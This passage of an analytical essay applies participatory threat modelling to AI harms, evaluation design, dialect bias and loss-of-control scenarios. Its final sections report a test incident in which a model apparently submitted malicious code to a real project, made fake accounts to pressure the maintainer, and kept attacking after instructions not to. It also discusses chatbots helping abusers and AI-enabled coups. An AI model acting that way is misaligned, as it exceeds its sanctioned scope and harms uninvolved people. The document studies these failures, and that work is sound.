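Part of the reason is that the workers disagreed about cameras. Twelve said that being filmed made them uncomfortable or frightened, but seven thought a recording could protect them against a false accusation. Immigration enforcement, on the other hand, made everything else worse. Public services in Britain can share data with the Home Office, the department responsible for immigration. A man who wants sex or money can therefore threaten to report a woman whose papers are not in order, and she may be too afraid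 to call the police. All the participants had secure status by then, but some lived with people who did not. One had hesitated to take a Covid test in case it brought an investigator to the house.

A threat model of a camera or speaker would not have included the Home Office obtaining medical records. The mitigations also differed. The researchers and workers produced an online privacy guide, but some workers asked for the visa rights that domestic workers had before 2012. A worker who can renew her visa and change employers can more safely object to a camera in her bedroom.

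The ranking should be read cautiously, because Voice of Domestic Workers campaigns for visa reform and its members have probably discussed immigration more than most domestic workers have. Słupska suggests that the group's politics may explain why its members understood government surveillance better than the migrants in an earlier American study did. The group's members are the organized critics Milanovich would consult, not Bright's random sample. A survey of workers outside the group might rank employers first.

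Later research covers AI as well. For *These Cameras Are Just Like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain about AI-driven smart-home devices in their employers' homes and their own. The threat model they built from the interviews includes employment agencies as adversaries, whereas a model of a single household would leave the agencies out.

### An AI agent for the household, modelled twice

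Researchers can try the same approach on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. In a hypothetical example, Daniel has bought an agent and connected it to the household's email, calendar, bank account, phone plan and front-door lock. His wife, Ruth, is secretly planning to leave him.

| | Conventional model | From Ruth's position |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Money, passwords, private documents | Being able to travel, spend and talk to people unwatched, and to keep evidence |
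| Adversary | A distant criminal who wants money | Daniel, the legitimate owner, who wants control |
| Access | A stolen password, or instructions hidden in an email that the agent reads | Ordinary requests from the administrator's account |
| Harm | An emptied bank account or leaked files | Daniel learns of her plan, cuts off her money or hurts her |

The abusers in Freed and colleagues' study had to go through the phone bill, the messages and the location app themselves. They were UI-bound adversaries, who could only do what the interface allowed. Daniel can ask an agent for a report every Sunday on where Ruth went, what she spent and whom she wrote to. He can request anything he can put into words, so he is limited mainly by what the agent refuses to do.

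The usual defences can also harm Ruth. Suppose she moves £400 to a new account late one night. The new payee and the late hour make the agent suspect fraud, so it freezes the payment and alerts Daniel. Bellini, who studies abusive partners, notes that designers of fraud prevention mostly think of attackers who want money, and can overlook a partner who wants control. A complete log of the agent's actions would help catch a criminal, but it would also show Daniel that Ruth had asked for the number of a shelter.

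Ruth could come to harm even if Daniel never asked the agent for anything. The agent might read an email from a divorce lawyer and add the appointment to the family calendar to be helpful. A conventional threat model would miss this harm because it involves no attack.

The designers could give each adult a private space and have the agent refuse to report on either adult to the other. This would help, but Daniel still owns the account and can demand Ruth's password. Słupska and Tanczer suggest that a smart lock could require every user to approve important changes, and could tell users when someone reads the log. With an agent, the approval rule would stop Daniel from removing Ruth, but it would also let him veto her attempt to remove him. Słupska and Tanczer admit that abusers could misuse many of the measures they propose.

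The agent also can't reliably tell which of the two is the abuser. An emergency button that lets a frightened person lock out their partner would be useful to Daniel as well. In her training slides, *Threat Modeling for Intimate Partner Abuse*, Galperin warns that abusers may exploit systems designed to help survivors and are much more persistent than most attackers. She also says survivors are the best judges of how much risk they can tolerate, and that their tolerance changes over time. A setting that is safe for Ruth in March may be dangerous in May, when she is about to leave. A designer who consults survivors once and never revisits the default will therefore get it wrong for some of them.

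### Evidence on AI and intimate abuse

In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested how far six chatbots would help someone like Daniel. In December 2025, they asked each chatbot for short first-person messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a woman's phone or sharing intimate pictures of her. They varied her relationship to the abuser, the kind of abuse, whether she had ever consented, and how strongly she resisted. This produced 320 scenarios, each worded five ways, or 1,600 requests per chatbot.

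Four of the six refused fewer than 1 per cent of the requests. The other two, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused most of them. To find out what made these two comply, Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of requests that were identical except for the victim, who was, for example, "my wife" in one version and "a stranger" in the other. The two chatbots complied 4.4 and 10.8 times as often when the victim was a partner.

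These multiples come from a sample weighted towards scenarios in which chatbots had already complied, so they measure how much the label mattered in that sample, not how often chatbots help abusers in general. In the full set of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 3.4 per cent of the time, or 0.7 per cent excluding messages that came with a warning. The tests are also a year old, and newer models may do better.

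Lyu and colleagues see a parallel with how the law has long treated violence at home as a private matter. Another possible explanation is that models have learned that requests about a partner are usually innocent, because many couples agree to share their locations and passwords. Either way, the results fit the conventional picture of a dangerous stranger fairly well, since the two more careful chatbots were most careful when the victim was a stranger.

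Real requests may also be harder to recognize than the ones in the test. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) points out that a partner who wants someone's location seldom gives control as his reason, and instead says that he loves her or was worried. It also notes that survivors now take their situations to general-purpose chatbots, which lack the safeguards of services designed for survivors. A chatbot may therefore advise both Daniel and Ruth, and Daniel's messages may sound more reasonable.

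Most of this evidence concerns text, but agents can also act. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) benchmarks agents that help with manipulation in relationships. Its labels include isolation, secrecy, surveillance and restriction of autonomy. They come from research on coercive control, the pattern of domination some abusers maintain over their partners. Someone who started from fraud or hacking would probably not have chosen these labels.

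Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people, don't fit the conventional model's list of assets. At least 25 of Freed and colleagues' participants had dealt with exposed intimate images. Some of the images showed another woman whom the abuser had passed off as the victim. With an image generator, an abuser can start from an ordinary holiday photograph, so the victim has no secret file to protect and better passwords won't help her. *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2025) lists AI-generated sexual content as a form of sexual abuse, alongside image-based abuse and non-consensual pornography. That classification is right, but a taxonomy doesn't measure how common the abuse is.

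### Where the method breaks

Participatory threat modelling relies on what people have lived through, so it works best for harms that are common but that experts have overlooked. If a fraction *p* of a population has experienced some attack, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 32 people, as in the domestic workers' study, a team has about a 97 per cent chance of hearing about an attack that has reached 1 person in 10, but only about a 3 per cent chance if it has reached 1 in 1,000. The team would need about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of hearing about the rarer attack. Recruiting through a support group raises the chance of hearing about the harms that the group deals with. No number of workshops is enough to find an attack that has never happened, such as one by an AI system with aims of its own. Participants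 in the workshops probably didn't mention a laser that imitates a voice, which was easy to find using STRIDE.

The method also requires a lot from people who may have little time or energy to spare. Each domestic worker received £50, and some joined from a park so that their employers wouldn't overhear. The grant paid for time in the workshops but not for Begonia's other work, such as organizing them and commenting on drafts. Słupska worried that any retaliation by the Home Office would harm the workers and not the researchers at Oxford. She also saw that a safety guide can make the people who already have the most to cope with responsible for their own safety. A team can reduce the burden by first reading existing testimony and talking to professionals. The 50 professionals in Freed and colleagues' study had served hundreds of survivors, who didn't have to tell their stories again for the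 research.

Assessing some threats requires specialist knowledge rather than experience of being at risk. To judge whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, a team needs to know which steps are hard and which of those the model makes easier. That takes a biologist, and it would be unwise to discuss the details in an open workshop. Developers' safety frameworks already cover this threat, and specialists should keep writing that part of the threat model.

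But a model of a biological attack also includes assumptions about what happens after the release. Planners may assume that sick people will get tested, so doctors will notice the outbreak early. The worker who hesitated to take a Covid test, fearing it would bring an investigator to the house, had a good reason not to come forward. A biologist could get every step of the weapon right and still overestimate how quickly anyone would detect the outbreak.

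## Designing evaluations and deciding who judges them

A threat model lists what could go wrong, and an evaluation measures how often it does. Most evaluations have five parts. The designers choose a concept to measure, such as toxicity, and write or collect test items. People or other AI models judge how the system did on each item. A rule combines their judgments, and somebody reports a number.

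Strong objectivity would change something at every step, though some changes matter much more than others. The five-part breakdown is an illustration. Several philosophers cited below draw on Harding or standpoint theory, but the teams who ran the experiments did not set out to test her method.

### The concept

In a focus group of disabled people, someone asked a chatbot for a story about a disabled person completing a task. It wrote about a man in a wheelchair who couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, until a little girl carried him across. The story contains no insults, so it would probably have passed a test for toxic language.

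For *I wouldn’t say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues ran 19 of these groups with 56 disabled people and paid each person $450 for about three hours. The chatbot wrote mostly about wheelchairs and missing limbs. In some stories, friends lifted a character out of a wheelchair without asking, and in others, magical beings cured a disability so that the character could be happy. Participants rarely called any of this toxic or offensive, but they suggested 33 other criteria, such as "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy", and wanted them added to the usual ones. These criteria would apply equally well to a new chatbot, although the one tested is now obsolete.

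In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare IQ tests with AI benchmarks, standard sets of tasks and measures for ranking systems, to explain why a choice of concept can't be purely technical. Both kinds of test measure what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and also praises it, so testers have to decide which abilities deserve the praise. Some psychologists tried to avoid this by defining intelligence statistically, as the hidden factor *g* behind people's tendency to do similarly well on different mental tests. But *g* may vary with the set of tests, and researchers defend IQ partly by showing that it predicts health and success at school and work, which matter because people value them.

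Two language benchmarks show how AI researchers choose what to test. SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into one score for general language understanding. HELM, a later benchmark, starts from a list of real uses of language models, scores models on each use in several ways, and states what the list leaves out. Its designers say they chose the tasks for social reasons. The choice of what to test has lasting effects, because researchers put their effort into the kinds of model that do well on a popular benchmark, and other kinds fall further behind.

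"Toxic" is also a thick concept, although it isn't one of Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's main examples. A team following Harding would ask the people affected what counts as a failure before writing a definition. It would also find out who wrote the existing definition and why. This is probably the most valuable of the five changes, because no later step can add back a harm that the definition leaves out. The work is also unfinished, because someone still has to turn the list of 33 criteria into a test by specifying, for example, how a rater would recognize an "assumptive" answer.

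### The test items

Red teaming is an evaluation in which people try to make a system misbehave. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared dialogues from their own red teaming at Google with those from two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. They also included conversations that users had flagged because the system behaved badly. A clustering program sorted up to 4,000 dialogues from each source by subject. Requests for advice and recommendations made up about 30 per cent of the conversations that users flagged, but only 0.4 to 1.3 per cent of each red-teaming set.

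Some of this mismatch is intentional, since red teamers look for attacks, not everyday disappointments. But the red teamers in the two earlier exercises had fairly open instructions, and they tended to choose crime, sexual fiction and stolen passwords. Users' complaints come closer to Harding's starting point, but they leave out people who never use the system, such as a claimant whose caseworker consults it.

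Test items can also misrepresent the people they are supposed to cover. Most tests of how models treat African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, use sentences that a program has translated from Standard American English. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), such sentences understate how badly models handle the real dialect. Its dataset instead starts with 17,479 tweets in the dialect and translates them into Standard American English. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the translations. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) similarly compares models' portrayals of disabled people with how disabled Reddit users describe themselves.

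People did not write any of this for researchers, though, and a tweet is a narrow sample of anybody's language.

### The judges

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give the fullest account of how to choose judges, in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They define "perspectival homogenization" as the suppression of relevant disagreement, without good reason, in some part of an AI system's development. A majority vote can exclude a dissenting judgment completely, while an average only dilutes it. They call perspectival homogenization a procedural risk, partly because the people who label data seldom see how their labels affect the finished system, but can control what they do with a disagreement.

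Fazelpour and Fleisher divide the decisions into three stages:

- Before the task, a team asks whether disagreement could improve the result, and whose perspectives it needs.
- During the task, it decides whether the judges work alone or exchange reasons, and how much friction and delay to accept.
- Afterwards, it decides what to record about the disagreement and whom to tell.

A poor decision at one stage can easily waste a good one made at the stage before. For example, a company might recruit disabled raters but then have each of them work alone and be outvoted.

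They also reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. Doctors disagree about how to label clinical data, and some of them are right. In another example, an evaluator spots a privacy risk that her colleagues miss, because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the system's output. She is right, but she would lose a team vote. This matters a good deal for AI safety, where many questions are factual, including whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It matters less when a computer does the marking, for instance by checking whether code runs. An outsider could then help mainly with the choice of test items.

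On the question of whom to include, Fazelpour and Fleisher separate belonging to a group from holding a standpoint, which people must work for. A company that recruits by demographic category alone may miss the insight it wanted while feeling confident that it has included everyone. They recommend working with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups. (Bright's worry, that outsiders will pick the members who agree with them, applies here as well.)

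The STAR study tested group membership only. Its 225 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues in January 2024, each of them an attempt to make a Google model break one rule of the company's content policy. When the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes, the attack targeted a group defined by race, gender or both. Most of the raters for those dialogues belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people who did not. The table gives the share of dialogues in which raters thought the model had definitely or probably broken the rule:

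| Rule | Raters from the targeted group | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the other raters on the two rules combined, 30 and 39 per cent, so the separate figures are safer to use. Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. The other raters were more easily satisfied by a refusal or disclaimer, but they were stricter in one respect, as they were more likely to fault the model for letting a user's remark go unchallenged.

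There were no correct answers to check the ratings against, so the higher rate doesn't show that the targeted group's raters were more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues give them priority because they know the abuse aimed at their own group and are the people it affects. That is a good reason to trust their judgment of what is hateful, but a weaker reason to trust their judgment of whether a dialogue breaks a written rule. The raters were also applying Google's definitions, so the study changed who did the judging but not the concept they applied. Red teamers from the targeted group were not detectably more or less successful in their attacks, perhaps because the instructions left red teamers little room to use what they knew.

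Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared human and AI judges of ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. They collected 175 ableist comments and 25 others, mostly from social media, and had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate some of them on a ten-point scale. Three toxicity classifiers, which are programs that platforms use to find abusive posts, and four language models rated all 200. The average ratings for some of them were:

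| Judge | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Perspective (classifier) | 3.34 | not rated | not rated |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |

Disabled raters gave the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Claude rated another comment too harshly, giving 6.6 for ableism to an explanation that a certain word is a slur, which disabled people rated 1.33. A platform that relied on Claude's rating might have deleted a campaigner's post.

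The gap between the two human groups is probably somewhat inflated, because Phutane and colleagues found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about them, which makes high ratings from disabled people more likely. Developers have since replaced the 2024 models, but the problem has persisted to some extent. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites several studies in which merely mentioning a disability led models to rate a sentence as more negative or toxic. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites another study in which GPT-based résumé screening marked down credentials connected with disability.

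### Combining the judgments

Suppose that five raters judge a message and that one of them belongs to the group it targets. She flags it with probability 0.9, and each of the other four flags it with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. (The numbers are invented.) A majority needs three flags. If she flags the message, at least two of the others must join her, and if she doesn't, at least three of them must flag it on their own:

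$$0.9 \times 0.348 + 0.1 \times 0.084 \approx 0.32$$

The majority therefore flags the message about 32 per cent of the time. If all five rated as she does, the majority would flag it 99 per cent of the time. Hiring more raters in the same proportions lowers the rate further. With 20 raters like her and 80 like the others, a majority flags the message only about 3 per cent of the time.

The real effect is probably smaller. If we use STAR's hate speech figures of 50 and 41 per cent and treat every dialogue as average, the same calculation gives 37 per cent with one rater from the targeted group and 50 per cent with five. The calculation also doesn't show that the first rater is right, because a majority would override her mistakes just as effectively.

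Other rules have costs of their own. Suppose each of the five raters also flags harmless messages 10 per cent of the time:

| Rule for flagging a message | Harmful message flagged | Harmless message flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A majority flags it | 32% | 1% |
| Anyone flags it | 98% | 41% |
| The targeted group's rater flags it | 90% | 10% |

The third rule works less well when the group's own members disagree, which they often do. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had 110 disabled people mark ableist phrases in short stories about people who shared their kind of disability. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one story, a blind character called Emily felt "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee filled the room. A third of participants thought this was ableist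 because it treats making coffee as an achievement. A majority vote would have passed the sentence, even though every voter was disabled. Smith and colleagues instead kept any phrase that at least two people had flagged for similar reasons.

Fazelpour and Fleisher prefer changing what judges tell each other to looking for a better formula. If raters must give reasons, the evaluator who knows about the other datasets can persuade her colleagues, and a rater with a poor argument loses influence. STAR uses a version of this that takes less effort. Two raters write down their reasons, and if their ratings are at least two steps apart on a four-step scale, a third rater reads both arguments and adds a verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), who cite Harding and Longino, add that individual raters don't have to be balanced, because several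 people with definite views can produce a balanced result if the process lets them engage with each other's views.

### The reported number

Around 2020, researchers developed ways to "detoxify" language models so that they would produce less abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four of these methods on GPT-2, an early model. All four reduced toxic output, the measure most people were watching.

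Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*th of *N* words the probability *p*ᵢ, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20. One detoxification method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". As the researchers increased the strength of a second method, perplexity on African American English rose from about 3 times the figure for White-Aligned English to almost 400 times, although it got that high only at extreme settings.

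Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the people who judged the training examples. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African American English had labelled harmless examples of it as toxic, and words for minorities were common in the toxic examples because minorities are so often abused. Trained on those labels, the methods learned to avoid both the dialect and the words. The paper also mentions Zo, a Microsoft chatbot whose inability to discuss Islam, though it could discuss Christianity, would have counted as a success under a toxicity score.

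GPT-2 is old, but versions of the problem persist. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate at matching human preferences when the text was in African American Language, and that they often scored such text lower. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, all six open models tested tended to switch to Standard English when continuing a passage in the dialect. The tendency was strongest after constructions like "ain't nobody". Safety training may not be the main cause, because the dialect is also rare in training data. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite an estimate that it makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets.

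To study safety behaviour, Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, keeping the task the same and varying how the user came across. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. They hardly ever refused requests in African American English, but their answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a model's help and without native speakers, so the result may not hold for real users. If it does, models can refuse Black users too often or protect them too little, depending on how those users phrase a request, and an overall refusal rate would average the two problems together.

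An average can also favour the wrong system. Suppose that 5 per cent of users write in a minority dialect. System A wrongly refuses 2 per cent of requests in the standard language and 10 per cent in the dialect, while system B wrongly refuses 3 per cent of both. System A has the better average, 2.4 per cent against 3, but it wrongly refuses dialect speakers more than three times as often as system B does.

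The obvious remedy is to report results for each group. If a test of system A has 1,000 items in the same proportions, only 50 are in the dialect, and five wrong refusals out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 21 per cent. The test therefore needs far more dialect items than the dialect's share of users would give it. The designers may also choose the wrong groups. In STAR, the model treated no single race or gender significantly worse than another. Differences appeared only for combinations of race and gender, with the model more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

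### Small panels, cost and unpaid work

Each disability group in Smith and colleagues' surveys had between 15 and 18 people. If five of 15 blind people object to the sentence about Emily, the share of all blind people who would object could be from about 15 to 58 per cent. That range assumes a random sample, but the participants all had a university degree and some training on diversity or disability. STAR's organizers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted.

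Panels like these can't speak for a whole group, but they can suggest criteria for a larger survey to check, as the organized claimants could in the welfare example. Without that survey, the approval of 15 raters doesn't justify a company's claim that its system is "approved by disabled people."

Cost is a fairly weak objection, at least for large developers. Gadiraju and colleagues' participants received $25,200 in total. A graduate student would struggle to pay that, but it is very little for Google, where most of the research team worked. Discussion costs more than voting, but a team can limit it to items on which judges disagree widely, as STAR does.

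The objection about labour is harder to answer. Smith and colleagues argue that it is unfair to expect disabled people to keep correcting everyone else's language, even for pay, and that they could never keep up with the volume anyway. They propose using AI for a first pass, and have some evidence that disabled people would accept it. More than 100 disabled people compared GPT-4o's notes on the stories with notes based on the first group's comments, believing that a machine had written both. Sentence by sentence, the participants agreed with the two sets equally often. Overall, 43.9 per cent preferred the AI's notes and 23.4 per cent preferred those based on the first group's comments.

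This seems to contradict Phutane and colleagues, whose disabled participants found AI explanations generic, clinical and condescending. The findings probably differ mostly because the studies compared different things. Smith and colleagues told the human annotators to sound objective, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal examples, which Phutane's participants missed in the AI explanations. GPT-4o also drafted the summaries of the human comments, which the researchers then edited. So the result shows that people like clear and consistent notes, but not that GPT-4o would have noticed the same problems if disabled people had never written about them. AI could reasonably apply criteria that disabled people have set, while a few well-paid people check the hard cases and revise the criteria.

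### Comparability and the loss of a single standard

If every team consults different people, nobody can compare their scores. Suppose a company uses outside raters for one model and raters from the targeted groups for the next. On STAR's figures, the failure rate for hate speech could rise from 41 to 50 per cent even if the two models behaved identically. The company can avoid this by having the new panel also rate a sample of the old model's answers, and by publishing each rater's judgments so that others can recombine them. STAR generates its instructions from fixed lists of rules, topics and groups, which also makes an exercise easier to repeat elsewhere.

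Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, cite Harding in arguing against a universal "gold standard" for methods that explain which inputs affected a model's output. One study found that SHAP, a popular method of this kind, did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, while another found that its explanations matched people's intuitions well. Whether SHAP is a good method depends on who is using it and why, so a single ranking of methods would mislead some users.

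But an official deciding whether a developer may release a model must answer yes or no. HELM's designers accept that a single score is sometimes useful because it simplifies decisions. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that choosing simplicity is itself a value judgment: "There is no value-neutral path to benchmarks with leaderboards." They are right, but the official still needs a way to decide.

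Having many standards also creates an opportunity for abuse, because a developer with 33 criteria and several panels can run them all and publish the combination on which its model looks best. A single standard has its faults, but it gives developers less room to pick a favourable result. Developers should therefore settle the criteria, the judges, the combining rule and the pass mark for each group before testing begins, and file them with someone outside the company.

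## Applying the method to misalignment and loss of control

The strongest objection to using strong objectivity on misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, has two parts. One is that nobody's life experience helps them tell whether a language model is deceiving the people who train it, whereas disabled people can judge whether a chatbot's story about them is demeaning. Neither a welfare claimant nor the chief executive of the company that built the model can read its internal computations. Someone has to run experiments to find out what the model is doing, and that person's place in society doesn't seem to matter.

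Harding's argument also depends on an institution serving some people at the expense of others. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would benefit, and there would be no marginalized group whose lives research could start from. Her own example of measles, which kings and slaves both catch, also suggests that the argument doesn't apply to harms everyone shares.

### Trees, electrons and language models

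Harding considered a version of the first half. Strong reflexivity puts researchers on the same causal plane as the things they study, which makes sense when they study people. But trees, rocks, planetary orbits and electrons do not think, so they have no self-understanding that could affect what they are.

She answers that scientists never study such things untouched by human concerns. They study "nature as an object of knowledge", which she hopes is systematically related to what is out there. An electron becomes a social object because it has meanings in the wider culture and because scientists approach it with curiosity, respect or indifference. They also inherit earlier scientists' arguments about it, and can criticize part of that tradition only by assuming the rest. She concludes that researchers and their objects are not significantly different in kind, even in physics.

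That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Culture and tradition help explain why physicists care about electrons and how they describe them, but they don't change an electron's charge, and Harding doesn't claim that they do. In her later work, she insists that facts are not relative in the sense of lacking reliable standards, and that each discipline has them.

A language model suits her argument better than an electron does, because people wrote the text it learned from and a company decided what it should refuse. Even so, her answer covers only part of the research. Suppose a team builds a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. If *h* is the list of numbers inside the model at some point while it writes an answer, a probe for lying might compute

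$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

where the team has fitted the weights *w* and the constant *c* to examples that people labelled as lies or as honest answers.

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 95 per cent of new examples of the same kind. Anyone with access can check this figure, and a data rater in Manila should get the same result as a billionaire. They can also check whether the model lies less when they shift *h* in the opposite direction to *w*, which lowers the probe's estimate. But somebody chose the examples, and if the lies in them were all told to the user or the developer, the 95 per cent figure doesn't show how well the probe detects lies told to a stranger on the user's behalf.

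The objection involves the same choice, since it is about whether a model is deceiving *its trainers*. A model that never deceived its trainers could still deceive a landlord, a voter or a programmer at another company, and those people would want a test for that. Harding's answer therefore affects which lies researchers look for, but it has much less to do with whether they have found one, so the objection is still right on that point.

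### Three assumptions in the usual threat model

The second half of the objection is weaker, because a catastrophe that ends the same way for everyone may still reach people by different routes. In a simplified version of the usual threat model for loss of control, a developer trains a system that is better than people at most work. The system has aims the developer did not intend, and it behaves well in testing because the developer would otherwise retrain it. After release it gathers money, computing power and access to other systems until nobody can stop it. Humanity then loses control of its future and perhaps dies out.

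This model assumes at least three things: that the developer is the rightful overseer, that humanity is one party, and that control is lost suddenly. Dropping each assumption in turn illustrates Harding's first demand, though she did not attempt this herself.

**The developer as rightful overseer.** The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". This doesn't specify whose intentions count. In the usual threat model, they are the developer's. Someone whose government or employer runs an AI model has reason to ask what happens if it does exactly what its owner intends.

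In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how AI could help people seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. AI systems that did the soldiers' and officials' work would remove that check. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models.

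Dropping the assumption changes what counts as a solution. Making a model more reliably obedient to its developer reduces one danger, but it also helps a developer who wants to take over a country. That developer would see a model that refuses to help as misaligned. Someone living under a dictatorship might also ask whether obedient systems could keep the government in power permanently, without any coup.

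**Humanity as one party.** People who fear that humanity will lose control assume that it has control now. A claimant whose benefits have stopped has little say over the institutions that run her life, while a finance minister has much more. A researcher who starts from the claimant's life would ask who loses influence first and what had been protecting the others.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) offers an answer to the second part. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to take some account of what people want. If AI systems take over the work, that pressure weakens, even if no model deceives anyone. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but these controls also weaken as the economy, the state and the culture come to depend less on people.

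Marginalized lives could supply evidence here, because some people, such as long-term prisoners and residents of states that live on oil revenue, already live under institutions that have little economic need for them. Most pensioners no longer work either, yet in many democracies they do fairly well, perhaps because they vote in large numbers and younger people expect to grow old. A researcher could compare these groups to find out which protections survive when an institution stops needing people's labour. One weakness of the comparison is that pensioners' votes are worth something partly because other people still work and pay taxes.

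In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which a very capable system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative ones. In the accumulative type, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

Some invented numbers show why this could be easy to miss. Suppose a country faces one serious shock a year and survives each with probability 0.99. Its chance of collapsing within ten years is

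$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$$

If the smaller harms reduce the yearly figure to 0.9, the chance of collapse rises to about 65 per cent, even though none of these harms is catastrophic and the shocks are no worse than before. An analyst who looks only for a system capable of destroying the country would miss the increased risk.

The people who bear the smaller harms will often notice them first. But plenty of injustices persist for decades without bringing down a state, so these people can't tell from their own position whether the harms are adding up, and someone still has to measure that.

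### What the method adds

By 2025, other researchers had asked the main question behind each assumption, drawing on the history of coups, economic and institutional reasoning, and the study of complex systems. The exercise is a poor test of whether Harding's method would have led to these questions by itself, because it is easy to "discover" an assumption after reading three papers that reject it.

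The method adds to the follow-up work by testing Kulveit and colleagues' general argument about institutions and people against particular cases, prisoners and pensioners, which could count for or against it. The method also gives researchers a reason to keep looking for assumptions beyond the first three, when the field might otherwise wait for someone to think of them.

Harding's second demand is that researchers explain why the assumptions lasted. One possible cause is employment. Many people who study loss of control work for AI developers or hope that developers will use their results, so they have a reason to choose a threat model in which the developer is the defender. Another is convenience, since only the developer can retrain the model. If employment were the main cause, researchers outside the companies should drop the assumption more often. Most of the people who wrote the three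 papers did work outside the large AI companies, but three papers are far too few to settle the question.

### A test that reached a stranger

The usual threat model also tends to place the danger after release, but in July 2026 a model acted against a real person during a test.

AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs an agent took action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

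In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) quotes it telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

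AISI and Anthropic both call these actions "unsanctioned", meaning outside the scope of the evaluation. This emphasis is odd from the maintainer's position. If AISI had authorized the attack, it would not have counted as loss of control, but the maintainer would have received the same code from the same fake accounts. When loss of control is defined by what the overseer wants, harm to the maintainer counts only because the overseer didn't want it.

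### Looking unreal

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the model did it. They replayed the situation with a simulated internet, starting from the model's own summary of its work so far. They expanded this summary with up to 16 clarifications that indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

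After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 in place, it carried on with the attack in 25 runs out of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 runs out of 25. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.)

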